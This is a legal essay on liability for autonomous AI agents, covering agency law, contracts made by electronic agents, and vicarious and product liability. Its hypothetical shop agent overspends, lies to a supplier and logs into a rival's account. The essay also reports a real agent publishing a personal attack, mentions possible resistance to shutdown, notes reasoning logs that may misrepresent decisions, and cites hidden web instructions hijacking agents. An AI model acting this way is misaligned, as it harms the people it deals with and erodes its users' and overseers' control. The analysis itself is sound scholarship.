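# Whether legal doctrines that treat AI as an instrument survive autonomous agents

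## What does it mean for the law to treat software as an instrument?

The law has generally treated earlier software as an instrument, a thing that people use, like a typewriter or a cash register. A program has no rights, duties or intentions of its own, so a court deciding who is responsible for what it does must trace those actions to a person, as that person's act, product or fault. This instrument view took shape around programs that carried out fixed instructions. Since late 2024, companies have been selling AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment card. Courts in the United States and elsewhere have begun to decide who is responsible for what these agents do, mostly using rules of agency, contract, product liability, negligence and criminal law that are much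 older than the technology.

To see the difficulty, suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to restock the shop cheaply and spend at most $5,000, then goes back to serving customers. By evening the agent has committed the shop to a $20,000 order, lied to a supplier to get a discount, and logged into a rival's account with a password it found. Neither the shopkeeper nor the company that built the agent asked for any of this.

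The seller of the goods now wants $20,000, the supplier who gave the discount wants the money back, the rival wants compensation for the intrusion, and a prosecutor may want to bring charges. The AI agent has no money and cannot stand trial, so each of them needs a person to hold responsible.

### Where the instrument view comes from

The plainest statement that software is an instrument is in agency law, the rules on when one person's conduct changes another's legal position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a non-binding summary of US judge-made law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One, the principal, shows a wish that the other, the legal agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent consents. An employee whom a shopkeeper sends out to buy stock is a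 legal agent, and purchases within the limits of the job bind the shop. Under comment e to § 1.04 of the Restatement, software can be neither principal nor legal agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program cannot be a principal or a legal agent because it is not a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. Its lack of intelligence matters little, since a child too young to make a binding contract for himself can still make one for an adult principal, given a minimum of physical and mental ability. Lawmakers have sometimes granted legal standing more freely. DeMott notes that maritime law makes ships themselves liable in some instances, although a ship does not appoint or control the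 lawyer who defends it.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reads the words "at present" as a hint that technical progress could lead to a different rule, and points out that the drafters cited a single article for their position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. On DeMott's reasoning, though, it is hard to see how better software alone could change the rule, because a program is not a legal person, however well it plans, until a legislature or a court makes it one.

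DeMott also concluded that if a program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on a "frolic", the old legal term for a private venture outside the job. DeMott would not allow this argument about software. On this view, a shopkeeper could not escape liability by claiming that the AI agent had gone off on a venture of its own.

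Judges had reached much the same conclusion decades earlier. In the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeal from Kansas, Alfred Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45 one Saturday morning in October 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told the insurer's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office but mentioned neither the accident nor when he had received the payment. The office entered the payment into its computer, which issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that Saturday, about 44 minutes before the crash.

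Under Kansas law, an insurer gives up a right only if it does so intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that it did not have to pay because nobody had intended the reinstatement, which was the unavoidable product of a computer. The judges disagreed. Several employees, including a claims superintendent, had known about the accident before the notice went out, and the company took more than a month to tell Bockhorst that he was not covered. State Farm also conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had reported the accident. The judges reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people supply, so people are at fault if it does not think as they do.

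That sentence reads like a general principle, but the ruling depended heavily on the facts. The court could identify who left something out and what he left out, and could show what the computer would have done if he had included it.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal had considered a contract made by machine a little earlier, in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970). Thornton drove up to an automatic car park with no attendant, a light turned green, and a machine issued a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excused the company from liability for injuring its customers. Thornton was severely injured when he came back for his car, and the company relied on that condition.

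Lord Denning asked when the contract had come into being. A customer dealing with a human booking clerk could, at least in theory, hand the ticket back. A customer dealing with a machine "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", but nothing will change. Denning therefore held that the company made its offer earlier, by holding the machine out as ready for business on the terms of the notice at the entrance. Thornton accepted by driving up to it, so the ticket came too late to add any terms. The two other judges were more cautious about this analysis, and Lord Justice Megaw reserved his view on the moment of contract. All three agreed on the narrower ground that the company had not done enough to bring so unusual a condition to Thornton's notice. Denning's account matters more for software because it explains how a machine can make a contract without having a mind. The proprietor forms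 the intention when setting up the machine, and the machine only carries it out. This account works well where the terms are fixed before the customer arrives. It fits less well where an AI agent negotiates the price, since no person settled on that price beforehand.

By the end of the century the same idea had reached legislation. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states to adopt, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Its official comment describes such a program as a tool with no independent volition, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. For example, if a carmaker's computer orders parts when the data fall within pre-set limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order, the transaction binds both firms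 even though nobody has reviewed it. The comment adds that, within the Act's useful life, programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", in which case courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

### Status, attribution and fault

The instrument view contains three claims, and an argument can defeat one of them without defeating the others.

The status claim is that software is not a legal person. An AI agent cannot pay a fine or damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observed in a June 2026 survey of the field. Because the claim rests on a legal choice, discoveries about what AI agents can do will not refute it, though they might persuade a legislature to choose differently. The claim implies that the AI agent does not owe the $20,000, but it does not determine who does.

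The attribution claim is that whatever software does can be traced to the act of some particular person, and so treated in law as that person's act. In *Bockhorst* nobody doubted whose computer it was. The shop's $20,000 order looks similar at first, since the shopkeeper switched the AI agent on and let it buy things. The login to the rival's account is harder to attribute. The shopkeeper gave an instruction about stock, the company that supplies the agent decided which sites it could reach, and the company that trained the underlying model produced a system that will try a password it comes across. Each of them did something, but it is far from obvious that any of them entered the account.

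The fault claim is that whenever the law requires a guilty state of mind or a lack of care, some person had it. The lie to the supplier is a difficult case for this claim because fraud normally requires someone who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The shopkeeper did not know that the AI agent had made the statement, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. Even if the words count as the shop's, there may be no person who lied.

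Existing law already treats legal personhood and attribution as separate questions. A company is a legal person but can act only through human beings, so courts need rules of attribution for companies as much as for machines. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out the argument that the AI was a separate actor. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that evidence on causation and foreseeability remains admissible.

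The shopkeeper's position is awkward. If the status claim holds but the fault claim fails, the people who lost money can sue only humans and companies, and each defendant may truthfully answer that it did nothing legally wrong.

### What a claimant or a prosecutor has to prove

How often that happens depends on the kind of case, because some parts of the law require fault and in others it hardly matters. The broadest division is between civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, one party sues another, usually for money, and normally wins by showing that its account is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may seek a fine or imprisonment. One event can lead to both. Prosecutors enforce the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute, and Amazon has also relied on it in a civil suit against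 Perplexity, which supplies an AI shopping agent.

Fault matters least in contract law. A shop that has agreed to buy $20,000 of goods must pay for them or compensate the seller, no matter how careful it was. The dispute over the order will therefore be almost entirely about attribution, meaning whether the shop agreed at all.

Most other civil claims for harm belong to tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The most used tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, that this shortfall caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Several of these steps involve foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person could have expected that kind of harm, even if not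 the exact course of events. The rival might argue that anyone who gives an AI agent open access to the web should expect it to misuse a password sooner or later. The shopkeeper would reply that ordinary people expect a shopping program only to make purchases.

Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Courts have long imposed it on people who keep wild animals or use explosives, so the keeper of a tiger that escapes and bites someone is liable even if the cage was well built. Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm done by a defective product, combines elements of strict liability and negligence. The claimant need not always show carelessness but must show a defect, which may lie in how the maker built the individual item, in its design, or in missing warnings. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a claimant might call an AI agent defective because it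 lacked guardrails or did not ask for human approval before a high-stakes action. A claimant could easily make that argument about an agent that can spend four times its budget without a confirmation step.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relation between them. The standard case is an employer who must pay for a tort an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not careless. If the law treats an AI agent as an instrument, the shopkeeper cannot use the excuse that the agent was on a frolic, acting outside its job. But it is also harder to hold the shopkeeper vicariously liable, because the doctrine requires a second person who committed a wrong, and the agent is not a person. If a human buyer had lied to the supplier in the course of the job, the supplier could have sued the shop without proving that the shopkeeper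 knew. When the buyer is an AI agent, the supplier may have to prove that the shopkeeper was at fault.

Criminal law usually demands the most. Besides the forbidden act, most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person fails to notice the risk. A shopkeeper who had seen the AI agent use other people's passwords and left it running would be in much more serious trouble than one who had never thought about it.

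A plaintiff may also win a case and still not be paid if the defendant cannot pay the damages. Such a defendant is called judgment-proof, and a small shop may well be. Liability deters people less when they have little to lose, so it matters which of the people behind an AI agent the law holds liable.

### What AI agents change

In the older cases, a person had fixed what the machine would do in each situation, so the search for a responsible human ended at whoever had set it up or fed it information. Kolt describes how AI agents break with that pattern. A language model that drafts text on request still works as a tool, because a person chooses the task and decides what to do with the result. An AI agent accepts an open-ended goal, makes its own plan, and carries it out through search engines, spreadsheets and other software, under only limited supervision. The instruction "Restock cheaply"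 leaves nearly everything open, and the AI agent chose the steps that hurt the supplier and the rival.

Access to real systems makes a bad choice more harmful. When a chatbot writes a false sentence, someone must still act on it before it has any effect. The shop's AI agent sent a false claim to a supplier, who then cut the price.

AI agents can also complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this in November for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original plot the time horizon doubled every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot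 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before the November update, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, about the most its tasks could then measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The number measures the difficulty of the work and is a poor guide to how long the software runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports running times for Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. The median stretch of work before it stopped or a person stepped in was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover one product and are nearly a year old in a fast-moving field, but they suggest that people were giving AI agents much less independence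 than the capability tests would justify.

Humans tend to supervise AI agents less on complex tasks. In Anthropic's sample of actions that agents took through its public interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, although they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic regards this as a change in the style of oversight rather than its abandonment, which seems fair. But the change is awkward for courts, because a user who steps in only when something looks wrong may have made no decision about a disputed action, such as a login, whereas one who approves every action plainly has. The claimant must then argue over how closely a reasonable person would have been watching.

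Models' judgment has not advanced in step with their skill, either. According to Newsroom America, the same METR update includes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models did better where success is easy to check. It is easy to check whether an order has gone through, but legal liability tends to depend on questions closer to those on which the models did worse, such as whether a bargaining tactic is honest or whether an agent has the right to use a password.

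Several companies may also be involved. The shopkeeper may have subscribed to one firm's service, which runs on a model trained by a second firm and connects to a third firm's payment system. The developer builds the model or the AI agent, the deployer gives it access to systems and puts it to work, and the user gives it the task. One firm can fill two of these roles, and several can share one. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the division of responsibility to become more complex as AI agents from different vendors work in chains. METR has already had to reconstruct how AI agents behaved and collaborated in the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The judges in *Bockhorst* had one insurer, one computer and a concession about what Dame had left out of his letter. The shopkeeper's rival would start with a log entry showing that someone had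 used the password, and would have to trace the act back through the records of companies it has never dealt with.

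## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

If the shopkeeper had sent a human buyer to restock the shop, the supplier and the rival could have relied on agency law. It decides when a buyer's promises bind the shop, and when the shop must pay for a buyer's wrongs even if the shopkeeper didn't know about them. Many people want to apply the same rules to an AI agent because it does the same kind of work and is also called an agent. Under present US law, an AI agent is not a legal agent because it is not a legal person. A legislature could remove that obstacle by statute, but software would still lack some of the traits that agency law assumes human beings have.

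### Consent, control and loyalty

Legal agency requires the consent of both the principal and the agent. A shopkeeper who gives an AI agent a task has consented as principal, but software cannot consent to act as a legal agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give this as a reason why present AI agents cannot enter a genuine agency relationship. Consent matters because a person who agrees to act for another takes on duties by agreeing. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that a company can program software to behave dutifully, but the programming does not create a legal duty, and software has no property or licence to lose if it misbehaves.

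Software comes closer to meeting the requirement of control. A principal must have the right to direct the legal agent, but that control need not be complete. The shopkeeper can instruct the AI agent, change the instructions and switch it off, though other companies control it too. One trains the model, another may host it and write standing instructions, and a third may build the shopping application around it and add its own instructions. The shopkeeper's request comes last, and the developer's instructions override it where safety or security is at stake.

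Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls an AI agent's developers its "shadow principals", with "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what it does while it supposedly acts for the user alone. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the phrase earlier and also apply it to platforms and advertisers. If the developer had tuned the shop's AI agent to favour suppliers that pay the developer a commission, the shopkeeper would believe that the agent was looking for the cheapest stock, and the supplier would believe that it was dealing only with the shop.

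Agency law allows one legal agent to serve several principals, but it assumes that they have appointed the agent openly and know about each other. Lee argues that current law cannot describe the developer's part in such a deal, and that the developer's hidden influence defeats the purposes of agency law. Lee proposes adapting the existing rules rather than abandoning them.

The developer's influence also affects loyalty. A legal agent is a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first. Under the Restatement, Kolt notes, an agent may not profit secretly from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Kolt argues that an AI agent can act against its user without having any interests of its own, for instance by using the user's confidential information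 to write personalised marketing. Some earlier scholars had expected software to be loyal, since a computer does not embezzle. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own as limited but growing.

Kolt also doubts that complete loyalty to the user is the right aim. An AI agent that serves only its user may ignore everyone else, and *Agents Aren't Agents* warns of an "AI henchman" that carries out harmful or illegal commands. A human legal agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. The shop's AI agent was arguably too loyal when it logged into the rival's account to find cheaper stock.

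The company that supplies an AI agent is a legal person, so it can consent, owe duties and pay damages. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that such a company could be the customer's legal agent. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) recounts how the job applicant Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday as an "agent" of the employers that rejected him. Under either theory, the company would be the legal agent and the software its instrument.

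### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

People who want to borrow from agency law mostly want its rules about authority and employers. A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This authority extends to steps necessary or incidental to the task. Instructions always leave gaps, so a legal agent must interpret them sensibly and sometimes ask the principal. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said which platform to use, what to sell, or how far the marketing may go.

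*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to approach people about Davos, but it is much harder to argue that he had authorised a five-figure payment.

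A human buyer's actual authority depends on what the buyer reasonably believed, and there is no agreed way to establish what an AI agent believes. A court could avoid this problem by asking what a sensible human buyer would have understood. No sensible buyer with a $5,000 limit would think a $20,000 order was acceptable, so the shop's AI agent had no actual authority to place its order.

The seller might still rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the legal agent has authority. The agent's own assurances are not enough. If the shopkeeper had given a human buyer the shop's e-mail account and payment details, and had paid for that buyer's earlier orders, a seller who knew nothing of the $5,000 limit could probably hold the shop to the deal. Frankfurt Kurnit says the way consumers set up and use an AI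 agent might similarly give businesses grounds to rely on it, but regards the question as unsettled.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the shopkeeper learns of the order and its terms and starts selling the goods, the shop has accepted the deal and must pay. Stanford Law School expects courts to consider ratification when an AI agent's supplier has exceeded its authority.

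Apparent authority and ratification are the easiest of these rules to apply to software, because they depend on what the principal did and what outsiders could reasonably believe. A court can apply them without deciding whether the software has a mind. Contract law has separate rules for deals made by software, so a court may not need agency law to reach the same result.

### An employer's liability, and its limits

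Authority explains how the shop might owe money on a contract. The supplier who was lied to and the rival whose account the AI agent entered have tort complaints, and the most useful rule for them is an employer's vicarious liability, often called *respondeat superior*.

The rule usually covers employees but not independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. A householder who hires a building firm, for example, is not normally liable when the firm's crane damages the house next door. The rule also does not cover acts outside the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves that scope by following an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts call a small departure a detour, for which the employer is still liable, and a large one a frolic, for which only the employee is liable.

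Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a worker was acting within the scope of his job. A man hired to move furniture stops on the way to buy packing tape for the job and also a lottery ticket. While there, he hits someone's car. Courts have decided many such cases, and the answer depends on the details.

An employee who breaks the employer's rules can still be acting within the scope of employment. If the shopkeeper's human buyer had lied to the supplier to get the shop a better price, the shopkeeper could not escape liability by showing that the staff handbook prohibited lying.

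### Should replacing staff with software reduce liability?

Most arguments for extending this rule to AI agents have three premises: an employer would be liable if a human employee did the same thing, the business that deploys the AI agent profits from delegating the work, and a business should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing people with software. The conclusion is that the business should pay as if an employee had caused the harm. Lior developed the analogy with employers in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), also by Lior, calls it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals.

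The premise about the human employee is true of many cases, including the supplier's, but it depends on comparing the AI agent with an employee when the business might have used a contractor. The difference mattered in a case about an assault by door staff at an English pub run by J D Wetherspoon, which had hired its security from a firm called Risk Solutions. According to Exchange Chambers, a High Court judge held in 2025 that the security firm was vicariously liable for its staff and that Wetherspoon was not. Thompsons Solicitors explain that Wetherspoon had not exercised enough control over the door staff to count as their temporary employer. If a shop that subscribes to an AI agent is more like a pub that hires a security firm, then by analogy the supplier of the AI agent is liable and the shop is not.

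The business that uses an AI agent and the company that supplies it both profit, so profit does not settle which of them should pay for the harm it causes. A business that chooses to work through others can fairly be asked to pay for the foreseeable harm, since delegation lets it do more, including more harm. Lior told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while the companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's "Labor Model" also considers control. As the NYU Journal of Law & Business describes it, a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee when it both benefits substantially from the algorithm and has substantial control over it.

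The premise about substitution is the hardest to reject. In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why anyone would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI is cheaper and also excuses the employer's mistakes. Firms would have a reason to replace careful staff with less reliable software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, hold that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This is a good reason to preserve liability, but vicarious liability is only one way to do so. Victims could also sue the business for its own negligence and the AI agent's supplier over a defective product. The premise supports extending vicarious liability to AI agents only where those other claims would leave victims with less than they would get if a human employee had harmed them.

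### The missing wrongdoer

The main legal objection is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that a tort is a breach of a legal duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort for which the employer would be vicariously liable. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, reaches the same conclusion and warns that replacing employees with AI therefore creates a gap in liability.

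A court could get round the objection by asking whether the AI agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it, and holding the business liable if so. This test is easy to apply when the agent logs in with someone else's password. It is harder to apply to a false statement, because fraud depends on what the speaker knew, and the court would have to invent a state of mind for the software. The Institute for Law & AI objects that this approach may gloss over important differences between people and AI systems. It considers giving AI agents real legal duties instead, which is close to the proposals for legal personhood. *Tort Law and AI* proposes that legislatures impose vicarious liability by statute. That seems the simpler solution, since a statute can make a business answer for its AI agent as it would for an employee, without anyone having to find that the software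 did wrong.

A claimant could also rely on the principal's own fault. A principal who carelessly selects, trains or supervises an agent is liable for the resulting harm, and Gabison and Xian would extend this to someone who picks an unsuitable AI agent for a task or fails to monitor it. The claimant would not have to show that the software itself committed a wrong. But the claim fails if the principal chose a reputable product and supervised it sensibly, a situation in which vicarious liability would have helped the claimant.

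### Can the law discipline an AI agent?

Agency law also tries to make legal agents behave well, and here software differs more sharply from people. Kolt's article uses agency law to think about these problems but does not claim that it applies directly to AI agents. It examines the three usual methods for controlling legal agents and finds all of them weak for AI agents.

Incentives such as bonuses and fines work because people care about money. An AI agent may not, and making it care about its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures would remain even with the right incentives, because an AI agent may be unable to do an unfamiliar task.

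Monitoring is difficult when software works faster than people can follow and takes unexpected steps. People also have to check systems that companies built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but they may fail in similar ways.

Enforcement against human agents normally relies on dismissal, legal penalties or damage to their reputation. The threat of prison or disgrace won't deter an AI agent unless someone trains it to avoid them. Its user can switch it off, but that may be costly if a business depends on it, and Kolt takes seriously the possibility that some systems will resist being shut down.

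These are good reasons not to rely on threatening an AI agent with legal consequences, but they are much weaker objections to vicarious liability, which gives the employer an incentive. A shop that has to pay for its AI agent's lies can buy a different product, set a lower spending limit or insist on approving messages to suppliers. Unlike an employer of human staff, it cannot also rely on an employee's fear of being sued or sacked.

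Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think software engineering can do much of this work. They use agency law as a list of harms, then look for technical ways to avoid them. Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program requests services from another. The receiving program carries out a request only if it fits the owner's rules. A payment service could refuse any order from the shop above $5,000, however persuasive the AI agent's reasons. They say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's control over a human agent, who can always decide to break the rules. They also rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, and on systems that explain an AI agent's actions clearly enough for the user to prevent or reverse them.

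Payment limits would have stopped the $20,000 order but not the lie, which went out as an ordinary message. A login system that receives a correct password cannot easily detect that an AI agent found it by accident. Desai and Riedl themselves say computer science has no equivalent of a fiduciary's duties about loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add these duties to a model's training. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), notes that lawyers and computer scientists already share the problem of incomplete instructions.

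### Two doormen

Even if courts accept the analogy with employees, they will have to decide what falls within the scope of an AI agent's job. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates the question with two nightclub doormen. One handles customers too roughly while keeping order, and the other leaves his post to settle a private score. The club is liable for the first doorman because he was doing his job, though badly, but not for the second, who had stopped doing it.

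Many worrying actions by AI agents resemble the rough doorman's. The shopkeeper asked the AI agent to buy stock cheaply, and it lied to the supplier to do so. On Weil's comparison, the lie was still part of the job, even though the method was forbidden. The judge in the Wetherspoon case reasoned similarly about the door staff, whose assault was an excessive way of managing the entrance.

An employee who acts on a grudge is harder to classify, even when the employee is human. In the English case of *Mattis v Pollock* (2003), a doorman got into a fight at his club and customers pursued him outside. Litigation Letter's *Vicarious liability for knife attack* recounts that he went to his flat about 500 yards away, came back with a knife and stabbed a man in the back about 100 yards from the club, leaving the victim paraplegic. The Court of Appeal held the club liable, even though the stabbing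 looks like private revenge. The judges asked how closely the attack was connected with the doorman's duties, and the club had encouraged and expected him to be aggressive and to manhandle customers. O'Sullivan (2011), in *Nightclub...fight club*, notes that the club was liable even though he had gone well outside those duties.

The reasoning in *Mattis* suits software better than the Restatement's test of whom the employee meant to serve. A court can examine a deployer's instructions to an AI agent, the tools the agent could use and its past behavior without deciding what the agent intended. A deployer that tells an AI agent to win by any means is in much the same position as the nightclub in *Mattis*.

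AI agents can also appear to act on a grudge. In February 2026, according to Yao, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write blog posts, and had not read this post before publication. Blogging was permitted, but the operator had not asked for an attack on anybody. A court that looked only at the permissions might treat the AI agent like the rough doorman, while one that looked at the target might treat it like the man settling a score.

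### Tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift

Yao tries to make such cases manageable by classifying the step that caused the harm rather than the whole incident. The classification draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. In tool use, a person directs each step. In joint planning, either a person sets the goal and the AI agent chooses how to reach it, or the AI agent recommends an action and a person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the AI agent replaces the goal with one nobody gave it. Each category has a counterpart in existing law.

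| Kind of interaction | Nearest legal parallel | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Ordinary product | Maker, if the product or its warnings were defective |
| Joint planning: a person sets the goal, the AI agent chooses the means | Client and independent contractor | Developer or deployer, if safeguards were missing; the user too, if the user knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning: the AI agent advises, a person acts | Professional and consultant | Developer, if the system hid its uncertainty; the professional, if the warnings were clear |
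| Autonomous drift | Employee on a frolic | Developer, under strict product liability |

A court would classify each step using the interaction log, which records instructions, messages and tool use. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the AI agent had permission to take that step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. High-risk steps include irreversible ones and those with legal consequences. On this test, Heyneman's sponsorship was joint planning, even though he had not agreed to it, because it was a means of getting into Davos. Yao would ask whether the product gave Heyneman a real chance to check so large a commitment, and would hold the developer or deployer responsible if it did not.

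The framework handles forbidden means better than simply asking about scope does, because breaking a rule while pursuing the user's goal does not count as drift. Its use of frolic is more doubtful. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so Yao has to bring in the developer under product liability, a different body of law with its own requirements. DeMott rejects the frolic argument for software and treats the software's user like the user of any other faulty machine. The disagreement matters most when the victim cannot recover from the developer, perhaps because it is insolvent or has given the model away for anyone to modify.

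Treating the user as the client of an independent contractor can discourage users from supervising AI agents. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warned that if liability depends on control, people who operate AI programs could avoid it by not controlling them. Yao partly answers this concern, since a user who knowingly puts an AI agent into autonomous mode after clear warnings may bear more of the fault. But a user who never looks at the settings could still face less liability than one who supervises and misses something.

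Yao's test also raises a problem of evidence, because it relies partly on the sub-goals the AI agent declared, and Kolt notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. A log could therefore make a drifting AI agent look as if it was still doing its job. Records of tool use are harder to misread, and Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and failed to keep proper records. In the rival's case, such records might show that the AI agent searched for cheap stock, came across the password, logged in and compared prices. A court would then have good grounds to treat the intrusion as part of the restocking.

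## Is a business bound by what its AI agent says and agrees to?

Contract law has had rules for deals made by software since about 2000, and under them a business is usually bound by the deals its software makes. The drafters wrote these rules for programs that place orders within fixed limits. Under the rules, a deal can bind a business even if no human knew about it, but courts must decide what happens when software agrees to something its user had ruled out.

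### Contracts that nobody reads

The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under § 14, the electronic agents of two businesses can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person, such as a customer ordering a book from a website. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in a comment that the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". A business therefore cannot argue that nobody meant to buy anything when the order went out. Lord Denning reasoned similarly about the car park machine, though that contract was with a human customer.

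The drafters left the substance of contract law alone, including the rules on terms and mistakes, and § 14 does not help a court identify the parties. For that, a court turns to § 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The comment treats the work of a person's electronic agent as the person's own act. But the drafters had little reason to consider an order that the user had forbidden, because a program that only followed its settings would not have placed one.

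Congress passed a similar statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Baker McKenzie explains that under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The firm reads this condition as giving courts discretion over when attribution is appropriate, and notes that few US decisions so far deal explicitly with AI agents.

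Several kinds of dispute could depend on those words. An AI agent may spend more than its user allowed, or a stranger may have interfered with it. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of the legal scholar Christoph Busch, who warns that hidden instructions in web pages could trick AI agents into purchases that conflict with what their users asked for. In both cases the order comes from the user's own software and account, but the user never wanted it. The text of the statute would let a court ask only whose software placed the order, in which case the user would nearly always have to pay. It would also let a court ask whether the user had in some sense authorised the deal, which brings back the rules on actual and apparent authority.

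### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10 of the Uniform Act, which covers errors, mostly protects people who deal with machines and does little for people whose own machines go wrong. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated ordering system can cancel the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The customer must also notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and have taken no benefit from them. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses to add a confirmation screen, since a seller who provides one can no longer lose a sale under this rule.

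When the electronic agent itself makes the error, the comment classes it as a system error, and this protection does not apply. But if the two businesses had agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that business can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

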